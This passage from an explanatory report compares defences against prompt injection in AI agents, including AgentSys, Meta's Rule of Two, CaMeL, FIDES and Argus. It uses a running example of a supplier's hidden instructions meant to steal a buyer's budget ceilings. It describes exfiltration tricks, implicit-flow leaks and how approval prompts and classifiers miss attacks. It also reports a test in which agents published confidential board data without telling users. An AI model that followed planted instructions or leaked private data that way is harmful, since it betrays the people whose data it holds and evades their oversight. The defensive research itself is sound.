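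The supplier can still lie about its price, and it may be able to work out the ceiling if it can see the result of the comparison. Suppose the program sends an enquiry to every supplier whose price is below the ceiling. The eleventh supplier could change its listed price each week and note whether an enquiry arrives. By halving the remaining range each time, it could find the ceiling among 1,000 possibilities in ten weeks, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. A human buyer who followed the same rule would reveal the same information, but might notice the odd prices. The program can also fail on a page whose layout the model didn't expect when it wrote the code.

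### Removing text after use

The context-minimisation pattern deletes text from the context when the agent no longer needs it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use it mainly against hostile users. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply.

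The purchasing agent could delete each supplier's page from its context after copying the delivery time. This would remove the hidden paragraph before the agent reached the twelfth supplier, but it would not prevent the theft, because one web request made while the page is in the context is enough. The agent would also have to download a page again to answer a follow-up question about it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns. For this task, one copy of the model could read each page and return prices and delivery times in a fixed format. A short program could compare the prices with the ceilings, and the mail software could send the table as plain text to an address that the buyer typed. The eleventh supplier could falsify its own row but would learn nothing from the comparison. This design works because the task is the same every week. An agent that handles whatever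 an employee asks would need a new design for each request.

### AgentSys: what isolation costs in tests

In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a more flexible system around isolation and tested it on the AgentDojo benchmark. They first measured how much an attacker gains when outside text stays in the context. In tasks that took four tool calls, an ordinary agent followed injected instructions 60.53% of the time if they arrived with the first result, 15.38% with the second, 5.88% with the third and never with the last. An early injection can influence every later step, although the tasks with early injections may have differed in other ways.

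In AgentSys, the main agent never reads raw tool results. Before each call, it lists the information it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the result in its own context, without the user's request or the earlier conversation, and returns the information as JSON, a standard format for structured data. Workers can call further tools, so the system can follow a link that nobody planned for. If a worker's call would change something or send a message, a validator model must approve it. The validator receives the user's request and a list of the tool calls, but no raw results. If it rejects the call, another model removes anything in the result that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

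Wen and colleagues tested six models with and without AgentSys:

| Model | Attack success, ordinary agent | Attack success, AgentSys | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30.66% | 0.78% | 63.54% | 64.36% |
| GPT-4o | 51.68% | 2.54% | 70.86% | 76.68% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.79% | 0.28% | 84.75% | 74.87% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.84% | 1.15% | 86.31% | 84.12% |
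| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.90% | 4.08% | 74.49% | 72.68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.11% | 3.45% | 38.15% | 26.40% |

The completion figures are for runs without an attack. With GPT-4o mini, the ordinary agent completed 66 of 97 tasks and AgentSys completed 64. Wen and colleagues conclude from the GPT-4o mini result that AgentSys slightly improves an agent's usefulness, but their overall figure gives AgentDojo's four settings equal weight even though some contain more tasks than others. Only GPT-4o clearly did better with AgentSys. With GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test, AgentSys prevented about 3.5 successful attacks per hundred attempts but completed about ten fewer of every hundred ordinary tasks.

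That tradeoff is poor for routine work but could be worthwhile for confidential files. The table also uses a fixed attack from AgentDojo, which GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly resisted even without AgentSys. Wen and colleagues tried adaptive attacks only on the GPT-4o mini version. An injection aimed at the worker's structured answer succeeded 1.43% of the time. One that an attacking model kept refining succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.94% in the banking tasks. These increases are small, but Nasr and colleagues attacked other defences with a wider range of methods.

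*Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that a system can have a low attack success rate and still fail to do its job during an attack. Wen and colleagues found that, with injections present, AgentSys completed 52.87% of tasks on GPT-4o mini, compared with 48.27% for the ordinary agent. IsolateGPT, an older isolation system in the same comparison, stopped every attack but completed only 6.25% of tasks even without an attack.

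Isolation without the validator and the cleaning step held attack success to 2.19%, but task completion fell to 56.10%. Those two parts therefore mainly help the system complete tasks. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, so it costs more to run.

AgentSys also has gaps that could allow data theft. The main agent accepts any valid JSON, even if it doesn't match the requested fields, and a text field can still contain instructions. The validator checks only calls that could change something, and downloading a web page would normally count as reading. A worker that obeyed the hidden paragraph might look up the budget ceilings and then open a web address containing them, and the validator would check neither step. A company could close that gap by treating every web request as a message to an outsider.

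### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick test for deciding when an agent needs restrictions like these. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as deleting a file or placing an order. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check.

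The lethal trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's rule also covers injections that do damage without sending anything out, such as one that makes an agent cancel the company's orders. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this addition but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even if it has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it could act freely only where nothing important was at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

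Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more consistent, but developers then have to decide which systems are sensitive. A table of delivery times becomes sensitive once the factory schedules production from it, even though it may seem harmless.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has one of the properties. Meta suggests that an email agent could avoid untrustworthy inputs by reading only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. But a friend can forward a hostile message. In ForcedLeak, the instructions were in the company's own customer database, which a developer could easily have counted as trusted. Meta's example travel assistant limits outward communication partly by opening only web addresses from trusted sources. Paul's attack on Claude showed that this fails if links on an outside page count as trusted.

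Meta acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule is most useful early in a project, when a developer can still easily remove a property.

### Web first, confidential data second

An agent doesn't need all its access at once. Meta allows an agent to start with web access and no private data, then switch permanently to private data and no outside communication. The purchasing agent follows the same order in its two sessions, reading the websites first and the budget ceilings afterwards.

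Meta's version can run in a single session, so the hidden paragraph is still in the context when the ceilings are added. The protection then depends on blocking every way to send data out, including images in the final email. Starting a new session and passing it only a table of numbers is safer, because the hidden paragraph isn't carried over.

The separation also has to last beyond one job. If the agent saves its summary in a folder or memory that next week's web session can read, the ceilings will be in the context when the agent returns to the eleventh supplier's page. The company has to keep the two kinds of session from sharing storage. Repeat visits can also leak information. If the second session finds a missing price, the buyer can start a new web session to look it up. But if the buyer rechecks only suppliers whose prices are close to their ceilings, each visit is a hint to the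 supplier that its price is near the limit.

The logged-out mode in ChatGPT's Atlas browser is a simple form of the first session, because the agent browses without access to the user's accounts. Willison calls this mode "very smart" and often runs coding agents in a similar way.

Each session should also have only the access its job requires, which is called the principle of least privilege. The web session needs the suppliers' names and addresses, but not the last prices paid. The second session needs one file, not the whole finance folder, and an email tool that can send only to the colleague. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise giving an agent no more access than its user has, and then reducing that as far as possible. The reduction matters because an employee can usually read far more than any single task requires, as with Copilot. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026)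 adds that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

Popular agents often lack such boundaries. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four put trusted and untrusted text into one context. They also enforced file restrictions at the same privilege level as the software that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over that software might bypass them. Operating systems have long kept such functions separate, and the researchers argue that the same techniques would fix many of the flaws.

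### What a person has to see before approving

Some tasks can't be split. A buyer who negotiates by email needs an agent that reads the supplier's latest message, has access to the buyer's price ceiling and writes a reply. Under Meta's rule, a person would normally have to approve each reply.

The approval protects the ceiling only if the buyer can see exactly what the agent will send and where. The prompt should show the full web address or recipient and the complete text, make hidden characters visible, and mark any figures from the confidential file. Ordinary software should build the prompt from the actual tool call, because an injection can influence a summary the agent writes. The software also has to wait for the buyer's answer before it sends anything. Notion's assistant asked about an outside image after the browser had already requested it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global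 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that agents should pause before consequential actions, present structured information, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

Many real approval prompts show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

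People who still answer the prompts often stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks with an agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

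The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee with real files. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic also had a product to promote, auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

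Asking for approval more often can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. In its model, each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, and beyond a certain point additional checks do more harm than good. The paper didn't study actual reviewers, but its result fits the pattern in Anthropic's data. An attacker could exploit this effect by making an agent produce many harmless requests before the harmful one.

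An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but it still makes mistakes. Anthropic reports that the security firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each and never succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the firm had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and didn't adapt them to auto mode. In a separate test by Apollo Research, which used synthetic attacks that included data theft, the classifier still missed 7% of the attacks after Anthropic had improved it.

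Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results.

A company can also ask its employees for fewer approvals and choose more carefully what it asks them to approve. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. Users also seem to examine whole plans more closely than single actions. In Claude Code they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, although many of those plans may have been poor solutions. That supports having the buyer approve a plan before the agent reads any website. The buyer would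 still have to check the emails, because the agent writes their contents after the plan is approved.

Reviewers may not notice when their attention slips, according to a preliminary study of 12 people who use AI in everyday life (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests testing reviewers' attention by planting known errors in an agent's work, and giving a reviewer who misses one a break or a different task. For the purchasing agent, a planted error might be a draft reply that contains a fake budget ceiling.

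Even an attentive buyer may miss a real ceiling that the agent has rewritten as a reference number or converted to another currency. The software can highlight such a figure only if it has tracked its source through every step of the agent's work.

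## CaMeL and FIDES: software that checks where data came from and where it goes

Information-flow control tracks data as software copies, combines and rewrites it. The software attaches labels to each piece of data and checks them before sending the data anywhere. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s, and several research groups have recently adapted it to AI agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of label. An integrity label records who could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

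When an agent combines two pieces of data, the software has to label the result. Let W(x) be the set of people who could have influenced x, and R(x) the set of people who may read it. If the agent makes z from x and y, then

W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y) and R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

When a result is made from two inputs, anyone who could have influenced either input could have influenced the result, but only people allowed to read both inputs are allowed to read it. In the purchasing example, only the buyer and the colleague in finance may read the budget ceilings, while anyone may read the eleventh supplier's page. If a model writes a text from both, the supplier could have influenced it, and only the buyer and the colleague may read it.

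Before sending z to a set of recipients P, the software checks that P ⊆ R(z), meaning that every recipient is allowed to read z. An email to the colleague passes, and a web request to the supplier's server fails. The check does not depend on how z is worded, so encoding the ceiling in Base64 or calling it a reference number makes no difference. For actions such as payments, the software can also require that no untrusted person influenced the decision.

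Language models complicate this because software can't tell which parts of the context a model used, so it gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. An ordinary purchasing agent that had read the ceilings would fail the check on the first website it tried to open, because the ceilings would be in its context when it wrote the address. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping such data out of the context of the model that plans the work.

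### CaMeL: a program written before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL adds labels to the dual-model pattern, which separates the planning model from the quarantined model. The planning model uses the user's request and descriptions of the tools to write a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, calls the tools and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. The interpreter runs a policy before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a policy as a Python function that receives the call, its inputs and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

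Suppose the buyer asks the agent to collect delivery times, email any supplier whose website gives none, and send the results to the colleague. The supplier file also contains email addresses. A simplified program might look like this:

```
1  suppliers = read_file("suppliers")
2  for s in suppliers:
3      page = open_page(s.website)
4      days = extract(page, "delivery time in days, or none")
5      if days is none:
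6          enquiry = extract([page, s], "write a short enquiry")
7          send_email(s.email, enquiry)
8      add s.name and days to table
9  send_email(colleague, table)
```

Line 1 loads the file. The company has marked the names and addresses as readable by anyone, but the past prices and ceilings as readable only by the buyer and the colleague. Line 3 passes because the web address contains nothing confidential. The hidden paragraph on the eleventh supplier's page contains an instruction for the agent to open another address with the budget figures added. Only the quarantined model reads that instruction, in line 4, and it can't open anything. The program has no step for opening a second address, so the original theft fails even without the labels.

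But the supplier has also left its delivery time off the page, so the program reaches line 6. The planning model made an easy mistake in this line by giving the quarantined model the supplier's whole row, including the ceiling, when it needed only the name. The hidden paragraph also contains an instruction to include the ceiling as a "reference number", and the quarantined model puts it in the enquiry. The interpreter combines the labels of the page and the row, so only the buyer and the colleague may read the enquiry. Line 7 addresses the enquiry to the supplier, so the policy blocks it.

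An enquiry to an honest supplier would fail too, because the enquiry's label depends on the data used to write it. Replacing s with s.name in line 6 would fix this. CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm a send that breaks a policy. Line 9 passes because the colleague may read everything in the table.

Many attacks fail because the agent fixes its program in advance. *The LLMbda Calculus* sorts AgentDojo's banking tests into 144 combinations of task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file that the program would never include. The other 47 could succeed within the planned steps, so stopping them depends on the policies. In one unexpected exception, a user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a loop that could carry out any tool calls specified in the file. With the policies switched off, two attacks succeeded this way.

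### FIDES: hiding data while the plan develops

In FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, the planning model chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing the whole program first. The software hides any result that would make the context's label more restrictive. The model receives a name in its place, such as PAGE-11, which it can pass to other tools without reading the contents.

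If the next step depends on the contents, FIDES provides two ways to inspect them. The planning model can send a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether PAGE-11 gives a delivery time. A policy may allow actions based on a yes or no answer, because it is too short to contain an instruction. The planning model can instead load the whole page into its context, which makes that context untrusted and restricts the model's later actions.

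If the purchasing agent chooses to read the eleventh supplier's page in full, the hidden paragraph may take over its planning. The model might then ask to open the supplier's web address with CEILING-11 at the end. The software would look up the real value and its label, find that the supplier is not allowed to read it, and refuse the request.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack written with knowledge of the agent's tools. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, excluding those the researchers judged the benchmark had miscounted, and what share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack.

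| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack that broke a policy, with or without FIDES, but FIDES got more work done under those checks. Costa and colleagues emphasise that it completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with the same checks, averaged over the four settings. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would also compare it with an unprotected agent, which completed about 84% of tasks on average, against about 50% for FIDES. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, handled the hidden values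 better and raised the advantage over the ordinary agent with checks to 16 points. Both models date from 2024, so FIDES may reduce task completion less with newer ones.

In CaMeL's original evaluation, two injections counted as successes. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one was a payment request in a document that the user had told the agent to follow. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching wrongly counted this as a successful attack.

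*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports new runs of CaMeL on the banking tasks. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs with each of two models, about half as many as with policies off. These runs come from a competing project, and many of the banking tasks depend on what a document says. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in task completion for systems like CaMeL at up to 30% across AgentDojo.

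Costa and colleagues did not optimise FIDES for speed, and they note that its questions to the quarantined model add time and tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports token use and cost for 17 tasks in which agents operated a computer through its screen. CaMeL used about 1.6 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent, and FIDES used about 29 times as many. CaMeL cost $5.40 and FIDES cost $76.07. The defended agents had up to five tries at each task, which may account for part of the increase. These figures are a poor guide to what either system would cost in an office, because of the repeated tries and because the agents were reading screens rather than emails.

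### What the systems guarantee

CaMeL confines an agent's tool calls to a program based on the user's request and other trusted information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Outside text can affect which branch of the program runs, as the missing delivery time did, but can't add a branch. The interpreter also applies the company's policies to the data in every call. However, CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its label tracking is sound, and Debenedetti and colleagues themselves called formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work.

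Costa and colleagues show that their label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data doesn't flow directly into anything an outsider can see. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from which actions the agent takes or when it takes them.

Both guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The user's request, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. A tool description that a supplier secretly changes, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, is outside the guarantee.
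- Data has the right labels when it enters the system. Salesforce's web-form text, which looked like an internal record, shows how this can fail.
- The company has written a suitable policy for every tool that can send data out, including unexpected ones such as saving a file in Copilot.

### Labels and policies that a company has to write

In its test, FIDES had better labels than a company could expect to have. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. It could treat all text from outside as untrusted, but the agent would then complete fewer tasks. The researchers also treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though they acknowledge that it may have gone to other people.

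Policies are just as easy to get wrong. In Kolluri and colleagues' version, the software always permits tool calls that the developer has classed as harmless, so classing web page downloads as harmless would leave the same gap as in AgentSys. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which considers how companies could use the system, recommends replacing Python with a language designed for security, because Python's flexibility makes programs hard to check before they run.

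Labels also tend to become more restrictive as work continues. Each combination of data can only add possible influences and remove permitted readers, until the agent can hardly send anything. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this label creep and says that agents need safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES wrongly flagged 94 of 140 control scenarios in which data did not carry through to the agent's later action, while the paper's own tracking system flagged one. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 cases in which data affected an action indirectly, though explicit secrecy doesn't cover indirect effects.

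A company can reduce label creep by labelling each field separately, as in the supplier file, and giving a model only the fields it needs. Costa and colleagues also point to a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label because the other messages were not in the model's context.

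### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some requests tell the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as "do the tasks on today's list". Costa and colleagues count about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as requests of this kind, but only 5% of its workspace tasks. CaMeL can prepare branches for outcomes that its planning model predicts, but not for unforeseen tasks. FIDES can read the list, but then can't take important actions on its own.

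Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, gives the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can avoid steps the software would block. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse, or vouch for, a text. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each task separately.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking a person anything. FIDES completed 50.1%, and an ordinary agent that needed approval for every important action completed 24.3%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across the benchmark (19.2 compared with 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

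These results are a good argument for flow control even where it prevents the agent from completing some tasks, since the software asks for approval only when it can't establish that an action is safe. But Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would reject any action caused by an attack, and Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts suggests that many people wouldn't. Mistakenly endorsing an email can also do more damage than mistakenly approving an action, because the software then treats everything in the email as trusted, including text the user couldn't see.

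### Leaks through choices, and false content

Explicit secrecy doesn't stop the eleventh supplier from working out the ceiling by repeatedly changing its price, because the enquiries it receives needn't contain the ceiling. The CaMeL paper analyses similar leaks, and *PolicySniff* (2026) summarises its answer, a strict mode that also tracks what each decision depended on. If the program tests whether a price is below the ceiling, the ceiling's label applies to everything that happens as a result, and the interpreter refuses to send the enquiry. That stops the leak but also blocks a useful purchasing rule, unless the buyer approves each enquiry.

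The strict mode has gaps of its own. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes one that depends on a branch the program skips. Applied to the ceiling, it works like this:

1. Set A and B to true. Both are public.
2. If the ceiling is above $5,000, set A to false.
3. If A is true, set B to false.
4. If B is true, email the supplier.

If the ceiling is above $5,000, step 2 makes A false and confidential, so the program skips step 3. B stays true and is never labeled confidential, because CaMeL relabels a value only when the program changes it, so the email goes out. If the ceiling is lower, step 3 makes B false and no email goes out. The supplier therefore learns whether the ceiling is above $5,000. CaMeL can also leak information because it retries a program after an error. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

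The planning model reads only the buyer's request, so the supplier can't directly ask it to write such a program. These gaps weaken the claim to guarantee security more than they help someone attack a purchasing agent today. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents a programming language that avoids these gaps and has computer-checked security proofs.

*PolicySniff* investigates a leak that labels on tool calls can't prevent, because it occurs below the level of the agent's software. Someone who shares a graphics processor with the agent measures how long their own work takes on it to infer which policy is in the model's context.

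Flow control also can't detect false information. An agent built with the language in *The LLMbda Calculus* resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, and both failures came from the same task. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. The agent had endorsed the file as trusted to do the task. Without endorsement, it blocked the attack but couldn't pay genuine bills from a file either. A false delivery time on a supplier's page would also pass every check.

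### Passing work to another agent

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that several agents can leak data even if each runs CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither agent's planning model read the instruction. But the coordinating agent put the summary, which still contained the instruction, into its request to a third agent that handled messaging. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

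The researchers ran this test without policies on data, so it shows only that control-flow integrity failed. Their fix sends outside data, with its labels, through a separate channel instead of putting it in the written request. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the new channel. Agents completed fewer tasks with the channel, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. The purchasing agent would have the same control-flow problem if it asked a separate email agent to write to suppliers.

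### Checks in the operating system

CaMeL requires a company to rebuild the software that runs its agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) describes a defense that avoids this by placing checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open files or make network connections, regardless of what wording led the agent to start those programs.

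Argus is a system that runs on Linux and attaches to an existing agent. It first works out from the user's typed request which files and destinations the task needs. If a program then reads a sensitive file, such as one holding passwords, Argus marks that program and anything it passes data to. A marked program can freely contact only the destinations the request covers. Argus holds any other attempt to send data while a separate language model checks whether it fits the task. If it doesn't fit, Argus stops the program, and the agent can look for another way to finish the job.

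The researchers tested Argus in 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones, with agents running real commands. It blocked 61.1% to 100.0% of attacks depending on the model, and 74.1% on average across the four models, so about a quarter still got through. The agents kept 96.8 to 98.4% of their usefulness.

Argus would be a weak defence for the purchasing agent. If the buyer's request named the forty websites, Argus would let the agent contact the eleventh supplier even after it had read the ceilings. If the request didn't name them, a language model would have to judge each connection, and it might allow this one because the agent has a good reason to visit the site. CaMeL labels the ceiling itself, whereas Argus tracks which programs and files may contain sensitive data. To run Argus, a company also needs administrator access to the agent's machine, which customers of Copilot or Agentforce don't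 have.

### Leaks without an attacker

Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes a test by the security company Cyberhaven in which nobody planted instructions. Agents running on five models had to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. They could read internal documents, including board papers and customer data marked confidential. The agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Those running on the three models with downloadable weights did so in 57 of 60 runs, and those on the other two did so in 30 of 40.

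The agents often recognised that the information was confidential and published it anyway. When an agent asked for permission, the simulated user told it to use its own judgement, which is less help than a careful employee would give. But in 69 of the 87 leaks, the agent had never mentioned the relevant material to the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied.

The test covered one imaginary company and one task that required publishing something, so 87% is not an estimate of how often office agents leak. An automated system classified the results. People reviewed 29 runs and confirmed a leak in all of them, but agreed with the system's exact classification in only 26. Cyberhaven (2026) launched a data-security product for agents on 5 November, less than four weeks before Business Quarter's article. It did not include the product in the test, so the results don't show whether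 the product works.

A check on permitted readers would have applied to these leaks. The public may not read the board papers, so software could refuse to publish anything made from them. The label recording who may read the data would also stay attached to a figure copied into a new report, which a rule against sharing marked files would miss. This matters because the three models with downloadable weights exposed whole files in only 16 of their 57 leaks.

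Kolluri and colleagues allow an agent to send data if either the recipients are allowed to read it or no untrusted text influenced the decision. That rule stops injections, but it would have let Cyberhaven's agents publish the board papers, because every document that influenced them came from inside the company. To prevent such mistakes, a company has to check that the recipients are allowed to read the data every time, even when no untrusted text is involved.

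It also has to decide what the public may read. The sales figures meant for the report would probably start out as internal data, like the board papers, so a strict check would block both. Someone would have to approve either the figures beforehand or the finished report. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a system that tracks which records an agent has seen and gives them to a checker along with the outgoing text. The records help the checker recognise paraphrases and coded references, but this approach depends on a model's judgement again.

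LeadDev describes a study with a case even closer to the purchasing agent. An agent negotiating a software renewal gave the vendor appropriate details, such as current usage, but also disclosed contingency budgets. A strict reader check would have stopped that message. But if an agent had a budget ceiling in its context, the check would also stop all its other messages to suppliers, even harmless ones, unless the buyer approved them.
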